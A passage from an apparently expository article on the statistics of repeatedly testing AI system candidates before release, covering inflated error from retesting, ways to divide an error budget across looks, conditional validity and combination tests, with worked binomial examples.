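| 2 | 800 | 238 | 77% |
| 3 | 160 | 226 | 41% |
| 4 | 32 | 214 | 13% |

Most good candidates pass early, so only 40 of the original 5,000 remain at the fourth look, along with about 4,290 bad candidates. Each bad candidate has only a 5% chance of passing, but there are so many of them that they account for most of the passes at that look.

The same calculation works with odds. A pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by $0.8/0.05 = 16$, and a failure multiplies them by $0.2/0.95$, or about 0.21. Starting from even odds, three failures lower them to about 1 to 107. A pass at the fourth look then raises them to about 16 to 107, a probability of 13%. The fourth test has the same level and power as the first, but by then the candidate is already very likely to be bad. Someone who started from even odds and saw only the fourth result would put the probability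 at 94%.

Given these figures, some retests may still be worthwhile. A second look releases 800 more good candidates and 238 more bad ones, which some developers would accept. The fourth look adds 32 good candidates and 214 bad ones, which is hard to justify. Over all four looks, 84% of the released systems are good.

*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) points out that the odds do not depend on the plan for stopping. The plan changes the probability of the observed results by the same factor whether the candidate is good or bad, so the factor cancels. The 13% is therefore correct whether the developer had planned four looks or would have gone on to forty. But the calculation needs all four results, so a developer who leaves out the three failures cannot use the odds to defend the release. It also needs an estimate of what share of candidates are good to begin with.

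### Why the passing cohort looks too good

A fresh random cohort gives an unbiased estimate of a candidate's failure rate, as long as the developer reports the result whether or not the candidate passes. If the developer reports only passing results, the estimate is too low on average.

In the 400-task test, a cohort passes only with 12 failures or fewer, so no released system can have a reported failure rate above 3%. A system with a true failure rate of 5% averages 11 failures, or 2.75%, in the cohorts it passes. A system with a true rate of 4% averages about 2.6% in its passing cohorts. The first system misses the standard and the second meets it, but their published scores would be almost the same. The bias is much smaller for a system that meets the standard comfortably, because it seldom fails a look and the developer leaves out few results. If its true rate is 2%, its passing cohorts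 average about 1.9%.

Suppose a frozen candidate has 21, 18, 20 and 11 failures in four cohorts of 400 tasks. The last cohort passes, with a failure rate of 2.75% and a p-value of about 0.02. The four cohorts together have 70 failures in 1,600 tasks, a rate of 4.4%. A single test planned for 1,600 tasks would have given a p-value of about 0.14, far from a pass. The combined rate may still be slightly too low because the series ended on a lucky cohort, but it is much closer to the true rate than the last cohort's rate is.

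*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that carry out physical experiments, warns that the best of many noisy results owes some of its lead to luck, so the data used to select it cannot also confirm it. Testing the released version once more, and publishing the result even if it is worse, corrects for this. Zhang and colleagues include this step in their release procedure, which uses separate data to describe performance after the decision. The extra cohort corrects the published score, but the candidate has still had extra chances to pass.

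### The claim that every look is a separate 5% test

A developer might reply that the released version passed a valid 5% test on tasks nobody had used before, and that earlier tests can't change that test's error rate. Rubin (2023) defends a general form of this argument in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*. Rubin argues that a researcher who collects data until a result is significant, and reports only the last test, is making a claim only about the hypothesis in that test. On this view, the claim's error rate is still 5%, and the familywise rate matters only to someone who draws a joint conclusion from all the tests.

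*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) traces the dispute to two ideas of what an error rate describes. Neither side has made an arithmetical mistake. In the error-statistical approach, an error rate describes how often the researcher's whole procedure, including unreported tests, leads to a mistake, while in the formal inference approach it describes only the inference the researcher formally reports.

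For releases, it is better to control the error rate over the whole procedure because the harm comes from whichever version reaches users. The developer releases nothing after a failed look and acts on the passing look because it passed. In *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing*, Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026) base their rule on this kind of selection. They argue that researchers should adjust for multiple tests if, and only if, they give some results more emphasis because of their small p-values.

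Hoffmann and colleagues illustrate the rule with a company that tests three doses of a drug and finds a significant effect only for the third. They say the company can report all three p-values neutrally without an adjustment, but it can't then recommend the third dose for sale, because recommending it gives that result more weight for being significant. In their view, this holds even if the company says it tested three separate hypotheses and made a separate decision about each dose. An AI developer who releases the third version after two failures is in the same position.

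Statisticians disagree about whether to adjust for multiple tests. Hoffmann and colleagues list published positions that range from abandoning adjustment altogether to finding no good reason to omit it in studies of biological markers. Trials with interim looks are one of the few settings where they find agreement that researchers have to adjust. A series of release tests resembles such a trial because it also ends at the first significant result, though Hoffmann and colleagues write only about medical research.

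Rubin also argues that optional stopping need not bias a conclusion about the direction of an effect if the researcher stops at any significant result, favourable or not. A developer who stops only when the candidate passes cannot use this defence.

The argument for separate tests is right about each individual test. If version seven is bad, its test has a 5% chance of passing it, regardless of the six earlier versions. But that figure doesn't measure how often the developer's release process ends in a bad release.

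### When engineers repair the candidate between looks

The 13% in the retest example assumes that the candidate doesn't change between tests. Engineers will object that they study the failures and fix the system before retesting, so a later pass may reflect a real improvement. Zhang and colleagues treat a repair after a failed test as a new statistical attempt, which needs either new data or a valid sequential plan made in advance. New data give that attempt a valid 5% test, but they don't limit the error over several attempts.

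Medical examiners face the same question when doctors retake an exam. *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions* compares passing by luck to a board game in which a player must throw a six to start, and eventually does so without getting any better at throwing. An earlier analysis of another medical exam found real improvement at the second and third attempts but none at the fourth and fifth, though it had little power to detect improvement that late. The study notes that luck and improvement are harder to tell apart for one person than for a group, and they are likely to be hard to tell apart for a single AI system too.

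How much a repair helps can be worked out by extending the retest example. Suppose that after each failure the engineers have a fixed chance of turning a bad version into a good one, and that they never spoil a good version. The probability that a passing version is good is then:

| Chance that a repair works | Pass at look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 77% | 41% | 13% |
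| 5% | 94% | 81% | 64% | 55% |
| 20% | 94% | 89% | 86% | 85% |

The engineers' objection is therefore serious. Even if only one repair in twenty works, a pass at the fourth look is more likely than not to be right. But the developer seldom knows how often repairs work, and a few pass/fail results give a poor estimate. Repairs can also break things that worked before, which would lower these figures.

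In the case most favourable to the developer, every look tests a new candidate that has an even chance of being good, regardless of earlier results. Each look ends in a good release with probability 0.4, a bad release with probability 0.025 and no release with probability 0.575. Bad systems therefore make up $0.025/0.425$, or 5.9%, of the releases at every look. A pass after three failures is as trustworthy as a pass at the first attempt, because the failures came from unrelated systems.

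The chance of *ever* releasing a bad system still grows with the number of looks. If the developer keeps testing new candidates after each release, the chance after $K$ looks is $1-0.975^K$, or 22% after 10 looks, 40% after 20 and 92% after 100. In 100 looks the developer would release about 42 systems, two or three of them bad. The chance grows because the developer releases more systems, while the share of bad ones stays the same.

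If the developer stops at the first release, the chance of a bad release rises from 2.5% with one look to 3.9% with two, and it never exceeds 5.9%. This limit depends on the share of candidates that are good, and it rises to 36% if only one in ten is. If none is good, the chance of a false release is again $1-(1-\alpha)^K$ for candidates on the boundary, which approaches 100% as $K$ grows.

The familywise error rate therefore inflates, even though the error at each look stays at 5%. The share of bad systems among the releases rises from look to look for a frozen candidate and stays constant for unrelated candidates. The developer can't know in advance how many candidates will be good, so a limit on the familywise rate has to hold even if every candidate is bad.

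## How can a total error budget be divided among looks on separate cohorts?

A developer can limit the chance of any false release by giving each look a share of the total error budget, as long as the shares add up to no more than the total. This works for any number of cohorts and any mixture of good and bad candidates.

### The sum rule

Let $A_j$ be the event that look $j$ releases a bad candidate, and let $\alpha_j$ be the look-level error, the most that the chance of $A_j$ can be. If the levels add up to at most $\alpha$, then

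$$P(A_1 \text{ or } A_2 \text{ or } \dots) \;\le\; P(A_1) + P(A_2) + \dots \;\le\; \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \dots \;\le\; \alpha.$$

The first step is Boole's inequality. To prove it, let $N$ be the number of false releases in the series. $N$ is at least 1 if there is any false release and 0 otherwise, so the chance of at least one false release is no greater than the average of $N$. That average is the sum of the separate chances, because averages add whether or not the events are independent. The proof also covers an endless series of looks.

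Dependence between looks affects how close the true error comes to the limit. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written passages, compares the cases. With ten looks, each at a level of 0.005, the overall error is 0.5% if the results are always identical and reaches the 5% limit only if no two looks ever make an error together. If the results are independent, as with disjoint cohorts, the overall error is 4.9%, so very little of the budget is wasted.

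The rule still holds if the developer stops at the first pass, because stopping can remove later errors but cannot add any. A developer who stops there makes a false release at look $j$ only if look $j$ passes a bad candidate and every earlier look failed. This is at most as likely as look $j$ passing a bad candidate in a series that runs to the end.

The rule holds even when looks are dependent, but it requires each look's own test to be valid. Dependence among the tasks within a look can make that test invalid. *EvoSteer* (2026), a paper on self-evolving AI systems, gives an example in which a single coin toss decides all eight comparisons between two equally good versions. One version wins all eight, and an analyst who treats them as independent gets a p-value of 1/256, or 0.0039. This is below the look's level of 0.00625, so the test declares a winner every time, even though the analyst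 has divided the budget correctly.

When engineers use earlier results to choose the next candidate, the limit $\alpha_j$ has to hold conditional on those results. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proves the sum rule under that condition for AI systems that modify themselves.

### Four ways to divide 5%

The simplest schedule divides the budget equally among the looks, which requires knowing the maximum number of looks. Three other common schedules use shares that shrink but never reach zero, so they allow an unlimited number of looks. The table uses a total budget of 0.05.

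| Schedule | Level at look $j$ | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 5 | Look 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split over ten looks | $\alpha/10$ | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Halving | $\alpha/2^j$ | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.0016 | 0.00005 |
| Inverse-square | $6\alpha/(\pi^2 j^2)$ | 0.0304 | 0.0076 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 |
| $1/(j(j+1))$ | $\alpha/(j(j+1))$ | 0.025 | 0.0083 | 0.0017 | 0.0005 |

Each halving step spends half of what remains, so the total approaches 0.05 without passing it. The inverse-square schedule relies on the sum $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$. The last schedule is easiest to check, because $\tfrac{1}{j(j+1)} = \tfrac1j - \tfrac{1}{j+1}$ and nearly everything cancels when the terms are added. After $J$ looks, it has spent $J/(J+1)$ of the budget. After ten looks, it has 9% of the budget left, compared with 6% under the inverse-square schedule and 0.1% under halving.

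In the running example, a candidate must have a failure rate below 5%, and each look uses 400 new tasks. The next table gives the largest number of failures a candidate can have and still pass, followed by the chance that a system with a 2% failure rate passes.

| Schedule | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 5 | Look 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split over ten looks | 9 (72%) | 9 (72%) | 9 (72%) | 9 (72%) |
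| Halving | 11 (89%) | 10 (82%) | 7 (45%) | 4 (10%) |
| Inverse-square | 11 (89%) | 9 (72%) | 7 (45%) | 6 (31%) |
| $1/(j(j+1))$ | 11 (89%) | 9 (72%) | 7 (45%) | 6 (31%) |

An ordinary 5% test allows 12 failures and passes the same system 94% of the time. Halving therefore reduces the system's chance of passing only a little at the first look, but a great deal by the tenth. The inverse-square and $1/(j(j+1))$ schedules are almost interchangeable at this cohort size because failures come in whole numbers.

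deVadoss simulated 24 rounds of certification with 400 tasks in each. In every round, the system had a 70% chance of being good, with a 2% failure rate, and otherwise sat exactly on the 5% limit. Halving certified only 21% of the good systems, while a full 5% test every time certified 94%. The chance of at least one false certification was 1% with halving and 23% with the full test.

Much of the rejection of good systems in these figures comes from halving, rather than from limiting the chance of any false release. If the developer knows there will be 24 looks, an equal split gives each one a level of 0.0021, which allows 8 failures. This split would pass 59% of the good systems at every look and keep the total error below 5%. The $1/(j(j+1))$ schedule would pass about 35% of them on average. Halving left most of its budget unused in the simulation, partly because most of the systems were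 good and partly because whole-number cutoffs are stricter than their stated levels.

### What a small level costs in tasks

The developer can restore the lost power with larger cohorts. This table shows the smallest cohort that gives a system with a 2% failure rate at least an 80% chance of passing the exact binomial test.

| Schedule | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 5 | Look 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split over ten looks | 450 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
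| Halving | 312 | 363 | 574 | 891 |
| Inverse-square | 278 | 408 | 583 | 715 |
| $1/(j(j+1))$ | 312 | 405 | 571 | 673 |

A single test at the full 5% level needs 234 tasks. Dividing the level by 10 raises this to 450, and dividing it by about 1,000, as halving the level at each look does by the tenth look, raises it to 891. Each tenfold reduction in the level adds about 220 tasks, so the required cohort size grows with the logarithm of $1/\alpha_j$.

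The logarithm appears because luck becomes exponentially less likely as the cohort grows. A system that fails 5% of the time gets through $n$ tasks without a failure with probability $0.95^n$. For this to be no more than $\alpha_j$, the cohort has to satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha_j)}{\ln(1/0.95)} \approx 19.5\,\ln(1/\alpha_j).$$

Halving the level adds about 14 tasks to this minimum, however small the level already is. If the level halves at every look, $\ln(1/\alpha_j)$ rises by the same amount each time, so each cohort needs about 14 more tasks than the last. With the inverse-square and $1/(j(j+1))$ schedules, $\ln(1/\alpha_j)$ rises only about twice as fast as $\ln j$, so the increase in cohort size shrinks from look to look.

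The formula also shows when a look becomes useless. With 400 tasks, $0.95^{400}$ is about 1.2 in a billion. If a look's level is lower than that, even a candidate with no failures cannot pass. Halving reaches this point at look 26, while the inverse-square schedule takes almost 5,000 looks and the $1/(j(j+1))$ schedule almost 6,400. A look can become nearly useless much earlier. At look 15, halving allows at most 2 failures, so a system with a 2% failure rate has a 1.3% chance of passing.

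Comparing a candidate with the incumbent can take far more data than testing it against a fixed standard. Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is sufficient for paired scores whose difference always lies between −1 and 1. If the true average improvement is $\mu$ and the test may miss it with probability $\beta$, the developer needs

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_j)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

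By this formula, detecting an improvement of three percentage points with 80% power takes about 20,000 pairs at a level of 0.05 and 28,000 at 0.005, so a level ten times stricter requires only about 40% more pairs. The formula assumes almost nothing about the scores, so a more specialised test may need far fewer. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, find the same logarithmic dependence on the level in tests that the developer can check as the data arrive.

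A budget can satisfy the sum rule and still leave the developer unable to release anything. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, simulated ten proposed updates to an AI agent under an inverse-square budget. The method divides each look's share further among the metrics, and between a sample that measures the update and a sample that checks the automatic grader against a trusted reference. By the tenth update, each bound has an error level of only about 0.00008.

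With 5,000 observations in each sample, Lonkar's method accepted between 53% and 76% of the beneficial updates, depending on how biased the grader was. With 20,000, it accepted all of them. It accepted no harmful updates at either size. The experiment was synthetic and used very general statistical bounds, so real agents may need different sample sizes. A developer should do the same calculation for the planned cohorts before committing to a schedule.

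### Spending early or saving for the end

A developer who expects an early pass has good reason to put most of the budget at the start, which is called *front-loading*. Suppose every candidate fails 2% of the time and the developer makes each cohort just large enough for 80% power. Under halving, it takes a little over 400 tasks on average to reach the first pass, because four out of five series end with the first cohort of 312 tasks. An equal split over ten looks takes about 560 on average.

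Front-loading the budget loses its advantage if the early candidates are poor. After three weak submissions, the developer has used most of the budget on systems that had little chance of passing. The equal split gives a higher level than the inverse-square and $1/(j(j+1))$ schedules from the third look onward, and a higher level than halving from the fourth.

When engineers expect to need several repairs, they can use a plan described by Xu and colleagues, which fixes the levels of the earlier looks and reserves the rest of the error budget for the last. With five looks, for example, the first four could have a level of 0.002 each, leaving 0.042 for the fifth. A system could then pass with up to 8 failures at each early look and up to 12 at the last, the same limit as in an ordinary 5% test. A system with a 2% failure rate would pass an early look 59% of the time and the final one 94% of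 the time. With an equal split over five looks, it would pass each one 82% of the time.

The final look is a natural place for the reserve because a good candidate that fails there has no other chance. The developer has to decide beforehand which look is the last, because if the fifth look uses the rest of the budget, none is left for a sixth.

Tangri and Calliess set the reserve from experience in a method called Dejavu, which tests control policies trained in simulation before they replace the policy in use. Each new incumbent brings a fresh instalment of the lifetime budget, following the $1/(j(j+1))$ schedule. The first candidate tested against that incumbent gets most of the instalment if earlier candidates usually passed, and less if they usually failed. The fraction held back for later candidates is

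$$\frac{\text{refusals so far} + 1}{\text{tests so far} + 2}.$$

The reserve is half the instalment when there is no history, and 30% of it after eight tests and two refusals. The developer can use past results to set this fraction because they fix it, and all the levels that depend on it, before collecting data on the new incumbent.

### When nobody knows how many looks there will be

If an error budget is split equally over ten looks, none is left for an eleventh. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026), which deals with medical trials that can keep adding treatments, likewise notes that an equal split needs a known maximum number of tests and that an endless series needs shares that eventually shrink. These smaller shares give later looks less power.

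The shares need not shrink as quickly as they do under halving. Bax and colleagues describe *geometric spending*, in which each look uses a fixed fraction $w$ of whatever remains:

$$\alpha_j = w(1-w)^{j-1}\alpha.$$

Halving is the case $w = 0.5$. With $w = 0.1$, the first look has a level of 0.005, as in the equal split over ten looks, and the tenth has 0.0019. The tenth look allows 8 failures in 400, compared with 4 under halving, and about 35% of the budget remains after it for later looks. However, the first look is weaker than under halving, allowing 9 failures instead of 11.

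Bax and colleagues also replace the square in the inverse-square schedule with a smaller power. The shares can be proportional to $1/j^v$ for any $v$ above 1, and they decline more slowly as $v$ approaches 1. At $v = 1$, the sum of the $1/j^v$ terms grows without limit. A slower decline leaves less of the budget for the first looks, so the choice of $v$ depends on when the developer expects to have a good candidate.

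If the developer can name a maximum number of looks $K$, shares proportional to $1/j$ can stay within the total budget. Wu and colleagues divide the shares by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K$ so that they add up to that budget. For ten looks, the levels run from 0.017 down to 0.0017, a compromise between an equal split and the steeper schedules. Setting the maximum too high is safer than setting it too low, and with an equal split it makes each test only a little stricter. Planning for 20 looks instead of 10 lowers each level from 0.005 to 0.0025, which reduces the cutoff from 9 failures to 8.

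### Moving unspent budget

A failed look uses up its level even though it caused no false release. The budget limits the chance of an error before the results are known, and every look gives a bad candidate a chance to pass. If the developer got the level back after each failure, they could keep testing at 5% without limit, which is the naive retesting that the budget is meant to prevent.

The developer can change the levels of future looks, as long as each level is final before that look's data arrive and the running total never exceeds $\alpha$. Each test's error probability still has to stay within its level, given earlier results and anything else that led to the choice of that level. In an equal split over ten looks, three failed looks leave 0.035. If a deadline then leaves time for only two more looks, the developer can give each of them 0.0175 and allow 10 failures in each instead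 of 9.

The developer cannot move budget to a look after seeing its result. Suppose the first candidate has 10 failures, one too many under the equal split, and a p-value of 0.0094. Moving another 0.005 from the second look to the first would let it pass. But a developer who would have done this for any near miss was using a looser cutoff from the start, and must count that cutoff against the budget whether or not the candidate passes.

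Because cutoffs must be whole numbers, a look can use slightly less than its assigned share of the error budget. With 400 tasks, allowing 9 failures has a maximum error of 0.0042, less than the assigned 0.005. The developer can calculate this before the test, so only 0.0042 needs to count against the budget. After nine such looks, enough of the budget is left for the tenth to allow 10 failures, which brings the total error to at most 0.0475.

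A pass can also free some budget for the next candidate. In *Online control of the familywise error rate*, Tian and Ramdas (2019) call their version of this *online fallback*. It adds a test's level to the next test's level if the test passes, and carries nothing forward if it fails. With the $1/(j(j+1))$ schedule, a pass at the first look raises the second level from 0.0083 to 0.0333, so the second candidate can pass with up to 11 failures instead of 9. If the second candidate fails, the third gets only its own 0.0042, which allows 8 failures.

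This doesn't break the limit, because the familywise rate is the probability of at least one false release. If the first candidate was good, its test could not have produced a false release, so its level added nothing to that probability. If the candidate was bad, a false release has already happened, and another would not change the familywise rate. Tian and Ramdas prove that online fallback keeps the error within the budget however the p-values depend on one another, and that it is at least as powerful as the same schedule without fallback.

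In simulations, the method had almost the same power as ordinary spending when good candidates were spread evenly through the series, because much of the recycled level went to bad candidates and was lost. It had noticeably more power when the good candidates were clustered at the start. The rule does not help a developer who stops after the first release. Some other methods add to the error budget after each release, but they control a different error rate.

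Dejavu combines online fallback with its reserve. During an unbroken run of passes, the level settles at about 65% of the whole lifetime budget instead of shrinking towards zero. In three simulated robot and navigation tasks, with 20 runs of each, it met its safety guarantee and earned more reward than the other safe methods. Twenty runs are too few to measure a small error rate precisely, so the evidence for the limit comes mainly from the proof.

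### What counts as a look

An error budget works only if the developer cannot leave looks out of the count. In the protocol of Wu and colleagues, the developer permanently records the level for each look before anyone sees a result, and subtracts it in full from the budget even if the test fails or a fault interrupts it. The proof would allow returning the level to the budget when a run crashes before producing any results, but subtracting it anyway removes the temptation to call an unpromising run a crash.

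The count must also continue when the software restarts. Under Lonkar's rule, a developer cannot reset it after a rejection, after withdrawing an update or after changing how new updates are generated. A test to replace the reference system also uses a place in the sequence. When several candidates run in the same round, they need separate shares of the error budget or a joint test. With five versions at the first look of a halving schedule, each would get 0.005 and could fail at most 9 tasks, compared with 11 for a single version.

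Development tests that cannot lead to a release do not use the budget. Wu and colleagues therefore count only confirmation attempts, and engineers can discard weak ideas beforehand without raising the error rate. But a development test counts as a look if a good score on it is enough for release. In one of their simulations, a procedure adopted every change that looked better on eight screening tasks. In 76.5% of trials of 40 rounds each, it accepted at least one change that brought no improvement.

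Companies could also evade the limit by giving one product several names, each with a new budget. deVadoss proposes giving each firm a single budget to divide among its products as it likes. The sum rule holds for any division made in advance, so a regulator could leave the shares to the firm, but would need to know which products belong to it.

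## When does a look's test stay valid if earlier results decide what is tested next?

Engineers use what they learn from a failed test to choose the next candidate, the size of the next cohort and the level of the next test. They can do this within the total error budget as long as each look's test is *conditionally valid*, meaning that its error rate stays within its level whatever happened at the earlier looks.

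### The condition and its proof

Let $F_j$ be the history before look $j$, meaning every earlier result and every decision already made, including the choice of candidate and of the level $\alpha_j$. The test at look $j$ is conditionally valid if, whenever the candidate is bad, its p-value satisfies

$$P(p_j \le u \mid F_j) \le u \quad \text{for every } u \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A conditionally valid p-value has to satisfy this after each history separately, while an ordinary p-value has to satisfy it only on average over all histories.

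A fresh random cohort usually meets the condition. If the developer freezes the candidate and then draws 400 tasks at random from the workload, the earlier results do not help predict which tasks are drawn. A system that fails 5% of tasks therefore has a 3.6% chance of passing the fourth look after failing three, the same chance it had at the first look.

Disjoint cohorts can still violate the condition if they come from a small fixed pool. Suppose the standard covers only the 800 tasks in a benchmark, which the developer splits at random into two cohorts. A frozen system that fails 40 of the 800 is at the 5% limit. If 28 of those failures fall in the first cohort, the second must contain the other 12, and the system is certain to pass the second test.

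With conditionally valid tests, the proof of the sum rule extends to levels chosen along the way. The history fixes $\alpha_j$, and it also fixes whether the candidate is bad, even though nobody knows the answer. If the candidate is bad, its chance of release given the history is at most $\alpha_j$. If it is good, a false release is impossible. Averaging over histories, the chance of a false release at look $j$ is at most the average of $\alpha_j$, so

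$$P(\text{any false release}) \;\le\; \sum_j E[\alpha_j] \;=\; E\Bigl[\sum_j \alpha_j\Bigr] \;\le\; \alpha.$$

The last step requires the levels to add up to at most $\alpha$ no matter how the results turn out. If the developer stops early, the remaining levels count as zero.

Tests that are valid only on average are not enough. Suppose a developer runs two borderline candidates on separate cohorts, sees both p-values, and then gives the whole 5% budget to the candidate with the lower one. Each p-value is valid by itself, and the levels add up to 5%. But the developer releases a bad candidate 9.75% of the time, because the levels were set after seeing the p-values they were applied to.

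Mahato and Dhungana (2026), in *ProxyGuard*, prove the theorem for an endless stream of candidates, each of which may depend on the earlier rounds. Their candidates are substitute datasets that a research group might release when it cannot share the original. They also simulated the stream, with 250 new records in each round, and compared a 5% test every time with the inverse-square schedule:

| Rounds | False approval by then, 5% each time | False approval by then, inverse-square | Chance that a good candidate arriving in this round passes, inverse-square |
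|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 27.1% | 3.0% | 91% |
| 25 | 54.9% | 3.1% | 81% |
| 50 | 79.8% | 3.2% | 65% |

The inverse-square schedule kept the error below 5%, but a good candidate that arrived late was much less likely to pass. The good candidates in this simulation had a risk of 2%, far below the limit of 10%. The test would lose power sooner for candidates closer to the limit.

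### The product form of the budget

Cheng, Spector and Janson (2025), in *Chiseling*, use a slightly more generous budget. Instead of limiting the sum of the levels, they require

$$1 - \prod_j (1-\alpha_j) \;\le\; \alpha.$$

After any history, a bad candidate fails look $j$ with probability at least $1-\alpha_j$. If every candidate is bad and the levels are fixed, the chance that all of them fail is therefore at least the product of these probabilities.

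The proof for levels that depend on the history needs one more step. Let $G_j$ be 1 if there has been no false release by the end of look $j$, and 0 otherwise, and define

$$M_j = \frac{G_j}{(1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2)\cdots(1-\alpha_j)}.$$

Given the history, the expected value of $M_j$ is at least $M_{j-1}$. A bad candidate leaves $G$ unchanged at look $j$ with probability at least $1-\alpha_j$, and dividing by $1-\alpha_j$ offsets the possible drop to 0. A good candidate cannot cause a false release. Since $M$ starts at 1, its expected value at the end is at least 1. The final denominator is at least $1-\alpha$, so the probability of no false release is also at least $1-\alpha$.

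To apply the rule one look at a time, the developer can choose any level up to

$$1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{(1-\alpha_1)\cdots(1-\alpha_{j-1})}.$$

If the first look has a level of 0.025, this leaves 0.0256 for the second, compared with 0.025 under the sum rule. With ten equal looks, each level rises from 0.005 to 0.0051, too little to change the cutoff of 9 failures in 400 tasks.

The product form depends on conditional validity even when the developer fixes all the levels in advance. Under this rule, two looks could each have a level of 0.0253. If their errors never occurred together, the total error would be 0.0506, slightly over the budget. Conditional validity excludes this worst case, which the sum rule already allows for.

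Cheng and colleagues' method looks for a subgroup of people who benefit from a treatment. It starts with everyone, removes some people, and uses only the results of those removed to decide whom to remove next. At each step it may test the remaining group, whose individual results stay hidden. These tests share much of their data, so dividing the budget among ordinary tests by the sum rule would be valid but needlessly strict. Cheng and colleagues use conditionally valid tests instead. An AI developer could narrow a release in the same way, to the kinds of task that a candidate handles well.

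The analyst does learn whether each earlier test passed. If a test failed, the remaining group's average must have been below a certain value. The next test accounts for this, so its cutoff is easier to reach. Pocock's boundary for two looks involves a similar calculation. Its level is 0.0294 at each look, but when there is no true effect, only 2.12% of the trials that did not cross at the first look cross at the second. The product form then gives an overall error rate of $1-(1-0.0294)(1-0.0212) = 0.05$.

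This 2.12% applies only if the analyst knows only that the first look failed. A system that narrowly missed the cutoff has a better chance of crossing next time, so an analyst who has seen the score cannot use the same figure to reset the level. The history therefore depends on what people have been allowed to see.

Cheng and colleagues' method had an error rate of almost exactly 5% in simulations where no subgroup benefited, and at most 1% in their other simulations. It also found better subgroups than setting aside part of the data for the final test did. In one comparison with 1,500 participants, its best result was 38% higher on their measure of benefit.

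### What the past may decide

Conditional validity separates choices that the developer may base on earlier looks from choices that the current results must not influence:

| Choice | Earlier looks may decide | The current results must not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | which version to freeze and submit | which of several versions was the real submission |
| Claim | the standard, or the kinds of task it covers | a narrower claim that the results happen to support |
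| Sample size | whether to run 400 tasks or 1,000 | whether to add more tasks |
| Level | any share of the remaining budget | a looser level after a near miss |
| Scoring | which tasks and runs count | which of the failures to leave out |

Changing the standard between looks keeps the tests valid but changes what a false release means. If a developer raises the allowed failure rate from 5% to 8% after two failed tests, the error budget no longer limits the chance of releasing a system that fails 6% of the time.

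**Extending a cohort.** Suppose a candidate fails 13 of 400 tasks, one too many to pass. An ordinary 5% test allows 13 failures in 410 tasks, so the developer could add ten tasks and release the candidate if it passes them all. A borderline system has exactly 13 failures in 2.6% of 400-task cohorts, and it then passes all ten added tasks 60% of the time. The option to extend therefore raises the chance of a false release from 3.6% to 5.1%. Extending the cohort after larger misses, or extending it repeatedly, would raise it further.

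**Picking the best of several candidates.** Mahato and Dhungana simulated choosing the most promising of 20 candidates, all of them bad. When they tested the winner on the same records they had used to choose it, it passed in 43.5% of 5,000 trials. On new records, it passed in 3.1%. Twenty independent tests, each with a 3.1% chance of a pass, would produce at least one pass about 47% of the time, so testing only the winner on reused records was almost as bad as running 20 separate tests. Correcting for all 20 candidates on the original records also worked, with an error rate of 2.4%.

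Letting outcomes decide which cases count can make a system more likely to pass than it should be. Suppose engineers review every failure and discard one in five because the task was ambiguous, but never review the passes. A system that fails 5% of the time then appears to fail 4% of the time, and its chance of passing rises from 3.6% to about 19%. This happens even if the engineers are right about every task they discard, because they keep equally ambiguous tasks that the system passed. They can avoid this bias by reviewing all the tasks before the run, or by having someone review them without seeing the outcomes.

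Choosing an analysis based on an earlier result can also raise the error rate. In Sun and colleagues' *Lifetime-valid decisions*, two statistical tests each had an error rate of about 5%, but using the second whenever the first failed raised the rate to 5.87%. Their protocol also allows only one run of an AI system on each case.

### Combining cohorts that test the same claim

When a budget gives each look a separate test, a near miss at one look does not help the candidate at the next. But if the developer keeps the candidate frozen, both cohorts provide evidence about the same claim. Adding up the failures from both cohorts and applying the ordinary cutoff for the total is safe only if the developer fixed the size of the second cohort in advance. *Combination tests* let the developer choose that size after seeing the first result.

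According to *Improving the Power of Economic Experiments Using Adaptive Designs* (2021), Bauer introduced the approach in 1989 and developed it with Köhne in 1994. Their version multiplies the p-values of the two cohorts and rejects the null hypothesis if the product is at most 0.0087. If the p-values are 0.09 and 0.08, the product is 0.0072, so the candidate passes even though neither is significant at the 5% level.

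The bound comes from a short calculation. For a borderline candidate, the p-values are independent and, at worst, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The product is at most $c$ if $p_1 \le c$, which has probability $c$, or if $p_1$ is larger and $p_2 \le c/p_1$. Therefore

$$P(p_1p_2 \le c) = c + \int_c^1 \frac{c}{x}\,dx = c + c\ln\frac1c.$$

This equals 0.05 when $c = 0.0087$. For the product 0.0072, it gives an overall p-value of 0.043. Neuhäuser and Bretz (2005), in *Adaptive designs based on the truncated product method*, give a bound of 0.00184 for three cohorts and 0.00042 for four. Multiplying by another p-value can never increase the product, so a candidate whose product falls below the bound early can pass at once.

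The developer can make an early pass easier by agreeing to abandon a candidate whose first p-value is at least 0.5. The first look then has a level of 0.0233, because

$$0.0233 + 0.0087\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.0233} = 0.05.$$

In the running example, this releases a candidate with 11 or fewer failures in the first 400 tasks and abandons one with 20 or more. For results in between, the first p-value sets the level of the second test at $0.0087/p_1$:

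| Failures in the first 400 | First p-value | Level of the second test | Failures allowed in 400 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.099 | 0.088 | 13 |
| 16 | 0.214 | 0.041 | 12 |
| 19 | 0.468 | 0.019 | 10 |

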